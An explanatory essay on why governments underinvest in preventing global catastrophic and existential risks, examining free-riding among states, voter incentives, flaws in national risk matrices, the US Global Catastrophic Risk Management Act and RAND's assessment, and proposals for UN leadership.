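Suppose ten equal states can each contribute $1 billion to a programme, and each contribution prevents $3 billion of expected damage, spread evenly across the ten.

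| What the states do | Result for a state that pays | Result for a state that does not |
|---|---|---|
| All ten pay | gains $2 billion | (none) |
| Nine pay | gains $1.7 billion | gains $2.7 billion |
| One pays | loses $0.7 billion | gains $0.3 billion |
| None pays | (none) | $0 |

A state gets back only $0.3 billion from each $1 billion it contributes. Every state therefore does better by not paying, whatever the others do, but if none of them pays, each forgoes a gain of $2 billion. More research would not help, because the states could agree on every figure in the table and still not pay.

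The result changes if the states are unequal. A large state that would suffer 40 per cent of the damage gets back $1.2 billion for each $1 billion it contributes, so it has reason to pay even if nobody else does. But if half of that benefit goes to people not yet born, and the state's government counts only the living, the return falls to $0.6 billion and the state no longer has reason to pay. This problem is extreme for existential risk, because most of the people who would lose from extinction do not exist yet.

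States do sometimes cooperate. Wiener's example is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, in which governments agreed to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The protocol resembles the case of the large state, because American officials estimated at the time that the United States would gain far more than it spent even if it acted alone.

### What voters reward

Elections may give politicians a further reason to neglect prevention. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) matched US federal spending on natural disasters with county results in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They compared each county with itself over time and allowed for national swings, so that lasting differences between counties would not distort the findings.

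The president's party did better in counties where it had spent more on relief. An increase from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points in the party's vote share, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. Spending on preparedness had no measurable effect on votes.

Yet Healy and Malhotra found that preparedness spending worked. They estimated that a 1 per cent increase over two four-year election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by 0.105 per cent. At average levels of spending and damage, an extra $6.7 million prevented $49.4 million in damage, or $7.37 for each dollar spent. Because a flood barrier lasts longer than one cycle, they added later savings, allowing for interest and wear, and reached a total of about $15 per dollar. The margin of error for the first cycle is wide, running from about $1.60 to $13 per dollar, though even the lowest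 figure would justify the expense. The estimate is also an average, and the best projects may already have been funded.

Governments spent far more on disaster relief than on preparedness, as if they had noticed that relief won votes. From 1985 to 2004, federal spending averaged $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. For 1985 to 2010, Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) puts preparedness at 3 per cent of the total.

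Only money that went directly to individuals won votes. Voters did not reward relief that paid for collective needs such as clearing debris, nor did they reward preparedness, even when a project started and finished within one presidential term. Short-sightedness therefore explains the results poorly. Protection against a global catastrophe cannot be handed out to individuals as money, so on this evidence a politician who paid for it should expect little credit even if it worked quickly.

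Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute the conclusion that voters do not value prevention. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and found that 69 per cent would put prevention before relief, while 20 per cent would do the reverse. Majorities of Republicans and of people with little trust in government also put prevention first. Participants also judged imaginary governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for disaster policy. Spending more on prevention increased a governor's support 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief.

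People can be more willing to support hypothetical taxes than real ones, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. Between 1990 and 2022, American state legislatures proposed 11 general-election referendums solely on preparing for natural disasters. Voters approved 82 per cent of them, compared with 75 per cent of such referendums on all subjects. Some followed a recent disaster, which probably increased support.

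The two studies are compatible if voters like prevention but seldom hear about it. Participants could see what the imaginary governors spent, whereas a real flood barrier that holds rarely makes the news. Politicians may also misread the public. Gilens and colleagues cite research in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief than prevention. If voters do like prevention, publicity could weaken the incentive to neglect it. But these studies cover storms, floods and disease, which voters already know about, and the result may not apply to supervolcanoes or AI.

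### After COVID-19

COVID-19 was a recent test of the claim that governments prepare only after a disaster. It killed millions of people, and new money for preparedness followed. In 2021 the European Union created a health emergency authority with a planned budget of €6 billion for 2022 to 2027. In 2022 the World Bank opened the Pandemic Fund, which helps poorer countries pay for laboratories and disease surveillance. Initial pledges to the fund came to less than $2 billion, although the bank and the World Health Organization had estimated the shortfall in international funding at about $10.5 billion a year.

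The United States considered a much larger effort in March 2022, when the White House asked Congress for $88 billion over five years to prepare for pandemics and other biological threats, but Congress did not approve it. In August 2025 the US health department began to wind down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million, and in January 2026 the country's withdrawal from the World Health Organization (WHO) took effect. Other governments continued more of the work they had started. In May 2025 WHO members agreed to raise their compulsory contributions by 20 per cent and adopted a Pandemic Agreement.

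The theory predicts roughly this rise and retreat, but fading memory is only part of the reason. American policy also changed because a new administration distrusted mRNA vaccines and the World Health Organization. Public opinion changed much less. When Gilens and colleagues repeated their survey in 2023, support for more spending on prevention had fallen by 6.6 points, and respondents still strongly preferred prevention to relief.

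The earlier shock of September 2001 had a narrower effect. Federal preparedness spending rose from $1.75 to $3.55 per person between the election cycles of 2000 and 2004, according to Healy and Malhotra, mainly because of grants to fire departments that were largely a response to terrorism. Excluding firefighting, spending fell from $1.59 to $0.53 per person. The federal government had prepared for another attack and spent less on preparing for floods and earthquakes. A disaster can therefore draw money away from other hazards, including those that existential risk researchers would rank higher.

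### Protection against events nobody has experienced

Some governments do pay for protection before a disaster happens. Switzerland has enough shelter places for its entire population, most of them built in case of nuclear war. Norway paid for the Svalbard Global Seed Vault, which opened in 2008 and stores duplicates of crop seeds from around the world. The United States funds most of the search for dangerous asteroids, although no large impact has occurred in recorded history.

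Swiss shelters, the seed vault and American asteroid detection would not exist if people could not take unfamiliar dangers seriously. These examples fit the argument about political incentives better. The shelters protect Swiss residents, so other countries cannot benefit without paying. The seed vault cost less than $10 million to build, which a rich country can afford without partners. The United States is large enough to gain a good deal from asteroid detection even if it pays alone. A costly measure that mostly benefits foreigners and future generations would be a harder test, and there are few examples of a government paying for one.

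### What researchers could do about it

If this view is right, better research alone will change little. Governments would adopt the field's proposals mainly after a disaster, and only for the kind of disaster that had just occurred. They would favour cheap measures and those with benefits at home. For example, they would be more likely to support a national food reserve than a global one, even if the research behind both were equally good.

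Researchers at Cambridge partly accepted this diagnosis in a report that the university described in *Governments need to take urgent action against global catastrophic risks* (2019). They found that political systems often give policymakers too little reason to consider long-term problems, especially where powerful interests are involved. They also blamed the civil service's lack of technical expertise and imagination. Yet they offered 59 practical options for understanding the risks better, so they evidently thought governments could improve without first changing their political systems.

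*The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 post by the head of a think tank on AI risk, argues instead that policymakers neglect catastrophic risks from AI mainly because nobody has discussed them seriously with most of the people who matter. It gives incentives a smaller role. He wants the field's additional effort to go into advocacy rather than research. Companies already do this well. Of 97 meetings that senior European Commission officials held on AI in 2023, 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. He acknowledges that his own organisation does the kind of work he recommends.

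His US figures give some support to both explanations. Forty members of Congress have publicly discussed human-level AI or the loss of control over AI, up from a handful in early 2023, so awareness can spread quickly. But he estimates that only about three of them push for safety even when it goes against their own interests.

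## The view that official risk assessment leaves the largest risks out

Governments plan mainly for the emergencies on their official lists, so some researchers blame the lists for the neglect of catastrophic risk. On this view, even a study of nuclear winter that convinces all its readers can have no effect, because official assessments have no place for it and no office is responsible for acting on it. The remedy would be to change procedures, which may be easier than changing voters or developing a reliable science of unprecedented events.

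### How governments rank their risks

A national risk assessment starts with a list of possible emergencies. For each one, officials write a scenario, such as a flood of a certain height or an outbreak of a certain severity. Experts then estimate how likely the scenario is within a fixed period and how much harm it would do. Officials sort both estimates into bands and plot them on a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side and impact along the other. Risks rated high on both get the most attention. Some governments publish the results as a national risk register, and others keep them secret.

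Many countries assess their national risks. The OECD's *National Risk Assessments* (2018) compares the assessments of twenty member countries, which use them to help decide how to manage risk. In Britain, a Cabinet Office team carried out the assessment and also wrote the public register, according to Hilton's *Written evidence (RSK0092)* to a parliamentary committee.

Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, whose count of hazards in United Nations documents was mentioned earlier, have made the most detailed case against this procedure. In *Assumptions, uncertainty, and catastrophic/existential risk* (2023), they examined five national risk assessments and found few if any global catastrophic risks in them. Kevin Kohler had found much the same in a review of nine assessments a month earlier. Norway's assessment came closest, with one sentence noting that a large volcanic eruption could cool the Earth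 by several degrees, but it did not discuss the effect on the world's food supply.

Official assessments omit the largest risks in large part because they often exclude unlikely events and often look less than five years ahead. *A rapid review of best practices in the development of risk registers*, which covers public health, found that five years was the most common outlook, although some authors used or suggested 10 to 25 years.

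### What a risk matrix conceals

Even when a catastrophic risk is listed, the risk matrix can make it look ordinary. For example, if the top impact band started at 1,000 deaths, two equally likely risks above that threshold would get the same rating, even if one would kill a thousand times as many people as the other.

| | First risk | Second risk |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in any year | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
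| Deaths if it happens | 2,000 | 2 million |
| Impact band | top | top |
| Expected deaths a year | 2 | 2,000 |

The top band of the risk grid has no upper limit, so it can include everything from a bad industrial accident to human extinction. When two such risks share a cell, a minister who looks at the grid has no reason to spend more on the one with more expected deaths, which are the number of deaths multiplied by the probability.

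Boyd and Wilson showed the same effect with six hypothetical risks, A to F. Risks B, D and F clustered near the high-priority corner of the chart, although D's expected death toll was twenty times B's.

COVID-19 exceeded the most severe pandemic scenario in most official risk assessments, even though it killed fewer than 0.6 per cent of those infected. Kohler found that only Switzerland and the Netherlands had top impact categories that roughly matched it, and neither country's matrix could have distinguished COVID-19 from something worse. When Boyd and Wilson tried the Swiss method in a workshop on how nuclear war would affect a country that took no part in it, they found the upper categories seriously inadequate.

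They would drop the matrix and rank risks by expected harm, after agreeing on the scenarios, the period and how to treat future losses. That would separate the two risks in the example, but the ranking would depend heavily on those agreements.

### Four choices that change the order

Boyd and Wilson ranked their six risks by expected deaths, then varied the time horizon (one year or fifty), the discount rate (zero or 3 per cent), the scenario (a challenging case or the worst case) and the decision rule. The ranking changed in seven of their eight analyses. Invented figures show how each choice can change the ranking.

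The time horizon matters most when an assessment has a probability cut-off. A yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 comes to about 0.2 per cent over two years and 4.9 per cent over fifty. If officials leave out anything below 1 per cent, both risks in the table are excluded from a two-year assessment but included in a fifty-year one. A longer horizon can also change how risks rank if one of them is growing, but not if they all stay constant, because their expected deaths then increase in proportion. Suppose storms cause 100 expected deaths every year, while a new technology causes 20 this year and the number rises by 10 each year. Storms rank first over one year, but over fifty years they cause 5,000 expected deaths and the technology causes 13,250.

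A discount rate reduces the weight of future losses. At 3 per cent a year, a death fifty years from now counts for less than a quarter of a death today, so 3,000 deaths expected then would rank below 1,000 expected now. Governments discount money because it can earn a return over time. Whether they should also discount lives is a moral question, and few readers of a risk register know that someone has already decided it.

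The choice of scenario can change how a risk ranks. A pandemic with a 1 in 50 yearly chance of killing 20,000 people causes 400 expected deaths a year. A worse one, with a 1 in 500 yearly chance of killing a million, causes 2,000. If earthquakes cause 1,000 expected deaths a year, the pandemic ranks below them in the first scenario and above them in the second.

The decision rule turns risk estimates into priorities. A government that ranks risks by expected deaths would put a flood that kills 50 people every year ahead of a catastrophe with a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of killing a million, because the catastrophe's expected toll is ten deaths a year. If it instead guarded first against the worst outcome, it would put the catastrophe ahead of the flood.

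None of these choices is a mistake in itself, but Boyd and Wilson object that officials make them without explaining or justifying them, usually with little public consultation. They propose an open online tool that would let experts and citizens change the assumptions and see the results.

### The result under conservative assumptions

Boyd and Wilson counted only people alive today, which avoids the moral assumptions that Cremer and Kemp object to. They looked one year ahead and considered only the existential form of each hazard, ignoring likelier and less severe versions. Several existential risks still appeared to carry greater expected harm than any risk that national assessments commonly include. Boyd and Wilson conclude that longtermism is not needed to get these risks onto the agenda and may even hinder that effort.

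These assumptions are conservative about ethics and time, but the result still depends on the probabilities. In the 2022 tournament, the median probability of extinction from AI was 3 per cent among the experts and 0.38 per cent among the superforecasters. Spread evenly over 78 years, these equal about 1,950 and 240 expected deaths a year in a country of five million people. Natural disasters have killed about 40,000 to 50,000 people a year worldwide in recent decades, or about 30 for a population of that size. Boyd and Wilson's conclusion therefore holds with either median, but it would fail if the lower one were ten times too high, which nobody can rule out.

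Asteroid impact, the best-understood extinction risk, accounts for far fewer than the 30 deaths. An asteroid about three kilometres wide strikes roughly once in ten million years, so even if it killed everyone, the expected toll in the same country would be half a death a year. The risks that would rank highest are mostly those with the weakest evidence.

Boyd and Wilson reply that official assessments already include risks with very uncertain probabilities. In 2015 the Swiss assessment put the yearly chance of a particular severe solar storm scenario at 1 in 80, and in 2020 it put the chance at 1 in 1,700. The Swiss and British assessments also estimated the chance of eruptions that would affect their own countries, but neither mentioned a 1 in 625 yearly chance of an eruption somewhere in the world on the scale of Tambora in 1815, which damaged harvests on several continents. This is a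 fair answer to the objection that catastrophic risks should be excluded because the figures are poor, but it doesn't show where those risks should rank.

### A risk that no department owns

Listing a risk achieves little if nobody has to respond to it. Boyd and Wilson (2021), in *Anticipatory Governance for Preventing and Mitigating Catastrophic and Existential Risks*, argue that individual departments will never manage extreme risks well. They are busy with daily operations, and each considers its own risks important, so none can judge how to divide money among all the risks. Most are also not assigned to watch for dangers that the government itself creates.

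The paper compares eight bodies that could do the task in New Zealand. A team in the prime minister's department would be close to power, but it might keep its findings secret or adapt them to suit its political superiors. A ministry for the future could gather experts in one place, but it would answer to a single minister. Peter Gluckman, a former chief science adviser, preferred the auditor-general, who is independent of the government but mainly checks accounts.

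Boyd and Wilson favour a parliamentary commissioner for extreme risks, working with a parliamentary committee. The commissioner would report to Parliament and have guaranteed funding and a fixed legal duty to publish.

They acknowledge that governments can neutralise such bodies. New Zealand's Public Health Advisory Committee was a statutory body but lost its influence under a government that did not support it. A series of reports on risk from the chief science adviser's office ended when Gluckman's term finished and the government changed. Governments can also ignore a commissioner's advice, as has apparently happened with the country's environment commissioner.

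Public opinion seems unlikely to prevent such an office. Boyd and Wilson (2025), in *From Disaster Response to Anticipatory Governance*, report that 56 to 63 per cent of New Zealanders in their own survey supported institutional reforms to manage global catastrophic risk, with majorities across the political spectrum. However, supporting a new office in a survey commits respondents to nothing, and it is harder to know whether a government would keep paying for it.

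### What the American statute ordered

The United States has gone furthest in writing these risks into official procedure, through the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022. The act gives the main duties to the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which coordinates the federal response to disasters. According to the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, each ten-yearly report must include:

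- expert estimates of the total global catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years
- separate estimates for the most worrying threats, where these are feasible and credible
- a comprehensive list of possible threats, including very unlikely ones
- a forecast of whether the risk will rise or fall significantly over the next ten years, and why
- proposals for better assessments and, where appropriate, new laws

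These requirements address several of Boyd and Wilson's complaints. Thirty years is far longer than the usual horizon, and officials are not allowed to leave a threat off the list merely because it is improbable.

The act also orders an annex to federal emergency plans, with a strategy for meeting the population's basic needs after a catastrophe. It requires planners to assume that several kinds of critical infrastructure have failed, that state and local governments are largely unable to function, and that the armed forces cannot help much. Because these assumptions could fit a nuclear war, an extreme solar storm or a supervolcanic eruption, planners can write the strategy without settling which catastrophe is most likely, and so avoid much of the dispute over probabilities.

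Within a year of adding the annex, FEMA must test the strategy in a national exercise. A report to Congress is due within a year after that. But the act sets no date for adding the annex, and neither deadline starts until it is added.

### The RAND assessment

RAND's assessment came out in autumn 2024, about ten months late. Willis and colleagues prepared it for the Department of Homeland Security and FEMA, and noted that it did not necessarily reflect the department's official opinion or policy. The table summarizes their main findings.

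| Hazard | Likelihood | Evidence | Next ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | deeply uncertain | little data or rigorous modelling | apparently rising, by an unknown amount |
| Asteroids and comets | a 3 km object about every 10 million years | geological record and astronomical observations | steady or falling |
| Climate change | below 1 per cent for warming above 4°C | good for the near term, weaker for later decades | rising |
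| Nuclear war | estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80 per cent | good on direct effects, weaker on indirect ones | rising |
| Pandemics | no single figure | strong that natural outbreaks will increase, weak on accidents and engineered pathogens | rising |
| Supervolcanoes | a supereruption about every 15,000 years | clear that they occur, limited on timing and global effects | steady or falling |

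Willis and colleagues judged that overall global catastrophic risk had been rising and would probably continue to rise. They attributed changes in this risk to four factors: new technology, the maturity of international governance, failures of human development that make societies less stable, and interactions among the hazards. Pielke emphasised that the assessment did not identify climate change as an existential risk.

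The act requires a combined estimate for the six hazards, but the summary does not give one, and the full report has a section titled "Why We Do Not Focus on Probabilities". A legal requirement to commission an estimate does not supply the evidence needed to make one. This lends support to critics who blame the research.

Willis and colleagues want governments to use comprehensive assessments to manage these risks, fund a larger research programme and work more closely with other countries. They recommend specific plans where the evidence is adequate, and planning methods that can cope with uncertainty where it is not. Some of their practical options are much more developed than others. For nuclear war, they list stockpiles of food and medical supplies, but they know of no credible way to prevent a supereruption.

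### What federal agencies had done by late 2026

Public sources do not make clear whether FEMA had written the annex or tested the strategy by October 2026, and agencies do not publish all their emergency plans. A National Level Exercise began in April 2026 to test whether federal, state and private organisations can coordinate a response, but it may not cover the act's strategy. Legis1, a service that follows Congress, cites research finding that the federal government has no formal system for tracking lessons across such exercises.

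FEMA has meanwhile lost staff and is handing responsibility to the states. NPR's *3 big changes are proposed for FEMA* (2026) reported in February that about 2,000 employees had left since President Trump took office. A draft report by a council he appointed proposed halving the agency's workforce from its size at the end of the Biden administration. The council approved the final version on 7 May, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA Review Council* (2026). WSKG's *A Trump council recommends overhauling FEMA. Here are 3 key changes* (2026) explains that this version would raise the damage threshold at which states qualify for federal aid by more than 50 per cent.

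The council's recommendations include standards for catastrophic planning and exercises, according to NSDA's *FEMA Review Council Releases Report* (2026). These standards are part of a proposal for state, local and tribal governments to lead and the federal government to support them, but the annex has to be based on the assumption that those governments can barely function.

By the autumn, FEMA had adopted this change of direction as its own policy. *A Redefinition of “Emergency Management” Could Upend FEMA’s Mission* (Gardner, 2026) describes a late September memorandum from FEMA's administrator, Cameron Hamilton, as "essentially redefining" emergency management. Common Dreams' *'Batshit Insane'*, a hostile account that draws on reporting by Politico, says Hamilton then told state officials to prepare to handle most disasters without federal help. It also cites a FEMA report that found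 state agencies typically short of staff and money.

States may respond by building up their own capacity. That would help in many disasters, but less in the case the act describes, where every state needs help at once and none can help another. The act remains in force, but it gives the Secretary no new authority beyond coordinating the assessments and reports, and its provisions on the annex and the exercise include no funding.

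### New Zealand's draft briefing

New Zealand's Public Service Act of 2020 requires department heads to publish a long-term briefing every three years, independently of ministers. In 2021, Boyd and Wilson hoped that the first briefings would cover extreme risks. In August 2025, the prime minister's department and the environment ministry released a draft briefing on long-term resilience to hazards.

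Boyd and Wilson praised the draft for acknowledging that hazards can be catastrophic and for putting prevention ahead of repair. But the draft dealt mainly with familiar natural hazards and left out most global catastrophic risks, including war. This is a serious gap for New Zealand, because a nuclear war between northern hemisphere countries could cut off the fuel its farms need and cause a nuclear winter that reduces its harvests, even if no weapon struck the country. As of 2021, officials also had a national risk register that reportedly covered 42 risks, but they kept it secret, so outsiders could not check whether it included the risks the draft left out.

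The American and New Zealand assessments differ partly because the laws behind them were worded differently. Congress told the Secretary to consult experts on pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, severe climate change and emerging technologies. RAND assessed the first five and chose artificial intelligence from the last. New Zealand's law required a look at the long term but named no hazards, and the drafters chose mostly ones they already knew. Two countries are too few to prove that wording decides the outcome, but the American list and the RAND chapters match closely enough to suggest that it matters.

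### Whether a longer list changes budgets

One objection is that adding risks to a register has little practical effect. The best evidence for this is pandemics, which were already listed. A New Zealand government matrix from 2011 showed a human pandemic as both relatively likely and catastrophic, yet the country's plans in 2020 concentrated on influenza. Decision makers had not considered closing the border or running quarantine facilities, the measures that eventually worked best there. Many local authorities do not know that national registers exist, although governments write them partly for local use.

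Defenders of wider registers can answer that listing a risk is necessary even if it is not enough. Officials cannot properly assess a measure to protect against nuclear winter if nuclear winter is not among the risks they compare. Boyd and Wilson add that publishing a register puts pressure on a government, because once it has named a danger it has to deal with it or openly accept it. This works only if somebody reads the register and asks about it.

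A rule that connects the assessment to departmental planning might work better. The Tony Blair Institute's *Forewarned is forearmed* describes an unnamed country where ministries must now include risk evaluation in their yearly planning and assign particular staff to analyse risk. The institute advised that government and has an interest in reporting success. It also cites a grateful official as support, but a change in spending would be better evidence. Still, the arrangement at least addresses the objection. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience* likewise urges organisations to consider how their risk assessments lead to action.

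### What this view predicts

If procedure is the obstacle, a legal duty to assess risks should work where persuasion did not. Countries with such a duty would probably produce assessments, cover the hazards that the law names, and continue the work after the legislators who wanted it have left office. Guidance that governments may ignore would probably achieve much less. For example, the European Commission recommends that national assessments include any risk, however rare, that would probably cost more than 0.6 per cent of national income, and that they cover at least the next 25 to 35 years. Every global catastrophic risk would meet these criteria, yet European assessments have mostly left such risks out.

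The American experience fits the prediction in part. Two decades of academic work had not led to an official American assessment of these risks as a class, but the act produced one within two years. A duty to write a report seems easier to enforce than a duty to prepare. The assessment was due to four congressional committees by a set deadline, while the annex, which would cost more and require agencies to work together, had no deadline or budget.

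Somebody had to persuade Congress to pass this statute, but a statute means that supporters have to win the argument once instead of every year. Britain is a partial exception to the prediction, because it has published a national risk register, an analysis of chronic risks and a resilience plan without a comparable act. However, its 2020 register mentioned nuclear attack but not nuclear winter, and it mentioned artificial intelligence only in passing.

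The next American report is due in December 2033. For it to appear, the law will have to survive at least two more presidential elections and the reorganisation of the agency that shares responsibility for it.

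## The view that the United Nations should take the lead

The American act can require one government to study catastrophic risks, but it cannot prevent a laboratory accident abroad or control how foreign governments handle their nuclear weapons. Because of this limit, supporters of the United Nations argue that an organisation to which nearly every state belongs should deal with dangers to all of humanity. They also argue that the UN has so far given these dangers too little attention.

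### What the United Nations has discussed

To gauge the UN's attention to existential risks, Boyd and Wilson (2020), in *Existential Risks to Humanity Should Concern International Policymakers*, searched for discussion of them in the UN Digital Library, the organisation's online collection of documents. They counted 97 mentions, of which 67 (69 per cent) were about nuclear war. The other 30 covered every other hazard and existential risk as a general category.

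They inferred that the UN was paying too little attention to serious threats. They called on member states to press urgently for action on artificial intelligence, synthetic biology (designing new organisms or redesigning existing ones), geoengineering and supervolcanic eruptions. They used as models the UN's existing efforts on nuclear war and on near-Earth objects, the asteroids and comets that pass close to the Earth.

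The count only weakly supports that inference. UN documents often deal with a hazard without calling it existential. A World Health Organization plan for a severe influenza pandemic, for example, might never use the word. Some discussion also leaves little trace in documents. In October 2015, Georgia's UN delegation and a UN institute for research on crime held a meeting where speakers warned delegates about artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Gizmodo covered the meeting, but a search of official papers could easily miss it.

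Mentions also don't show whether anyone has acted. Asteroids can account for at most 30 of the 97, yet Boyd and Wilson regard the UN's work on them as an example to follow. Nuclear war dominates the count, but the United States and Russia still had around 4,500 warheads each in 2017, according to the Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk* (2017), which Finland's government sponsored.

*The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024; first issued in 2019) maps the treaties, organisations and expert groups that deal with each hazard separately, which avoids the problem of vocabulary. Rhodes and Kemp found that international law covered nuclear weapons and climate change, though usually without clear means of enforcement, and left solar geoengineering and catastrophic uses of AI largely or completely uncovered. They also found that no central body had the power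 to foresee global catastrophic risks or coordinate the response to them. These findings support Boyd and Wilson's concern about AI and geoengineering much better than the count does.

Both studies describe the UN before it became more interested in the subject. Nobody seems to have published a comparable count since 2020. That year, the UN's Human Development Report carried an essay by Toby Ord, *Existential risks to humanity*. Ord also advised on a 2021 report by the Secretary-General and urged international institutions to address risks worse than COVID-19, according to *Major UN report discusses existential risk and future generations (summary)*. In 2023 the UN's disaster-reduction office published Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues' *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, on the causes of global and existential catastrophes. A new search would probably find more mentions of these risks,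 but it still could not show what governments had done about them.

### The argument from universality

The case for the UN does not depend on the count. Its supporters make four main claims:

- Catastrophic risks cross borders.
- Every state bears them, including states that did nothing to create them.
- Only an organisation open to all states can speak for everyone at risk.
- The UN already has treaties, agencies and a disaster-reduction system to build on.

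They conclude that the UN should lead the world's response.

Nuclear war is the clearest example of a danger that can harm states which did not create it. Only nine UN members have nuclear weapons. The Global Priorities Project cites a model in which a war with 4,000 weapons cools the world by about 8°C and makes it impossible to grow food for four or five years. Only the United States and Russia have enough weapons for such a war. In some models, even a regional war with 100 weapons puts two billion people at risk of starvation, although this estimate may be too pessimistic. Most of those people would live in countries that did not take part in the fighting and had no say in how it began.

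Solar geoengineering could create a similar injustice without a war. It would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight into space, most likely by spreading fine particles in the upper atmosphere. One country could start on its own, even if others wanted less cooling or none, and some of them might try to reverse it. A government could blame the programme for a drought that would have happened anyway. If a country built up a thick layer of particles and then stopped replenishing it for more than a few months, perhaps because of a war or a pandemic, the world would warm very quickly.

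A risk does not need a universal organisation just because it crosses borders. *What could go wrong?*, an essay on catastrophic hazards, describes research that found the most dangerous ones have several features in common, including worldwide reach and responsibility shared between separate governments. The effects of an asteroid impact would be global, but the Global Priorities Project notes that one powerful country might be able to deflect the asteroid alone. Preventing nuclear war, by contrast, takes the cooperation of most or all countries. The fact that a risk crosses borders is therefore a much stronger reason to consult every state than to involve every state in the solution.

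Asteroid defence also shows why consultation matters. A partly successful deflection could move the point of impact from one country to another. The UN has an expert group that plans space missions against asteroids, open only to states able to contribute to them. But the group's work also connects to the UN's committee on outer space, which any member state may join and had 92 members in 2019. Its recommendations go to the General Assembly for discussion and approval. Rhodes and Kemp consider this arrangement reasonably representative, because specialists do the technical work and every state can still comment.

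Supporters can argue that this kind of legitimacy matters because people who may die from a decision have a claim to be heard before others make it, and because governments may be readier to follow rules they helped write. Neither a national government nor the G7 can give the rest of the world the same say in its decisions as the UN can.

The UN represents humanity only roughly. In the General Assembly, Tuvalu has the same vote as India, authoritarian governments vote on behalf of people who never chose them, and future generations have no vote. The UN is still more representative than a smaller group of states, which would have all these defects and also leave out most of the world's governments.

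The UN's universal membership could also help fund protection. The Global Priorities Project expects individual nations to underinvest, since each can leave the cost to others, and a treaty that states can choose whether to join might not solve this. The General Assembly can put a programme in the UN's central budget, to which every member must contribute, and a state that falls two years behind can lose its vote in the Assembly. This is an advantage over voluntary cooperation, provided that the largest contributors pay and the UN's budget can cover the programme.

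### What already exists

Extending an institution is usually easier than founding one. *UN Specialized Agencies and Governance for Global Risks*, a book chapter on global problems that have mostly emerged since 1945, points out that the UN has grown far beyond the institutions in its Charter. States have repeatedly added agencies as they recognised new dangers, so supporters of UN leadership can present work on existential risk as a continuation of what the organisation already does.

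Existing disaster plans might also serve several hazards, because asteroid impacts, supervolcanic eruptions and nuclear war can do similar damage. Rhodes and Kemp observe that the UN's asteroid arrangements focus on finding and deflecting objects, and rely on general disaster planning for the aftermath of an impact. Improving that planning, for example with a better way to share food when harvests fail worldwide, would therefore help with all three.

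The existing UN system would have to change first. Its main agreement is the Sendai Framework of 2015, under which governments try to reduce deaths and losses from disasters. In their 2021 article on New Zealand, Boyd and Wilson complain that the framework omits global catastrophic and existential risks. New Zealand's disaster strategy, which follows the framework, omits them too. National plans can therefore repeat an omission in a UN framework. Supporters can take some encouragement from this, because national plans might also follow a framework that named these risks.

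Few researchers have examined whether the UN can manage existential risks. Rhodes and Kemp knew of only a handful of studies on the UN or international law, and judged them rather cursory. Reinmar Nindler's 2019 article, which focuses on AI, is one of the few to address the question directly.

Abdenur (2019), in *Is the United Nations ready for the Anthropocene?*, examined how the UN's experience of catastrophes had shaped its methods since states founded it to prevent another world war. The Anthropocene is a proposed name for the present age, in which human activity alters the whole planet. Abdenur asked how well the UN's methods suit newer risks, including some hazards that people once thought entirely natural but that human activity can trigger. She divided the task into anticipating, monitoring, communicating about and responding to risks. An organisation might well be good at some of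 these and poor at others, so a single verdict on the UN's fitness would not be very useful.

### Attention, assessment and rules

Some supporters of this view want the UN to draw attention to catastrophic risks, others want it to assess the science, and a few want it to make and enforce rules. The UN would need very different amounts of power for these roles.

Drawing attention to risks is the least demanding option, and Boyd and Wilson mainly asked for this in 2020 when they urged states to raise neglected threats at the UN. The Global Priorities Project made more detailed proposals. Its researchers held three workshops, in Oxford and at Finland's foreign ministry in Helsinki, which produced more than 100 ideas. They chose three of these with help from over 50 researchers and policymakers.

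One of these was to build international support for reducing existential risk. The options included official declarations, reports, training courses, political representation for future generations and a UN Office of Existential Risk Reduction. The other two were to develop governance for research on solar geoengineering, and to hold international exercises for a severe pandemic caused by an engineered pathogen. Most exercises at the time dealt with modest outbreaks in one country.

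Because declarations and training courses cost little and don't require states to give up any authority, states can easily adopt them and then ignore them. An office with its own staff would be more useful than a declaration, because the staff would have a duty to keep raising the subject after delegates had turned to other matters.

*Human Proof Our Global Governance System*, a 2024 brief from the United Nations University's policy research centre (UNU-CPR), argues for such institutions on the psychological grounds that people have evolved to be short-sighted, so global governance should be designed to compensate. This answers part of the earlier argument about human judgement, since an office can keep monitoring a danger that nobody remembers. The brief is less persuasive on political incentives, because the governments that neglect these risks at home also instruct their delegates at the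 UN.

Assessment would require experts, a method and access to information. The fullest proposal of this kind comes from the United Nations University, the UN's research organisation. *The New Geopolitics of Converging Risks*, its January 2019 report by Pauwels, examined how AI was combining with other technologies and what this meant for the UN's efforts to prevent conflict and other crises. Such combinations can be dangerous even when each technology seems manageable, as when an AI system makes it easier to design a pathogen. According to the university, the report analysed current trends, developed scenarios and offered principles for responsible use.

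Pauwels recommended a Global Foresight Observatory. A small team inside the UN would bring together governments, companies and other organisations to work out, using the same method, how the technologies might develop. The resulting scenarios would help the UN plan ahead. The team would also keep track of which organisations had relevant knowledge or influence as the technologies changed.

This design must include companies. The UN works mainly between states, but in an article on new technologies, the United Nations (2018) acknowledged that AI and related technologies were increasingly beyond states' control. A panel of only government delegates might know little about what companies were building. But companies would have to share information they consider valuable, and the UN could not compel them to.

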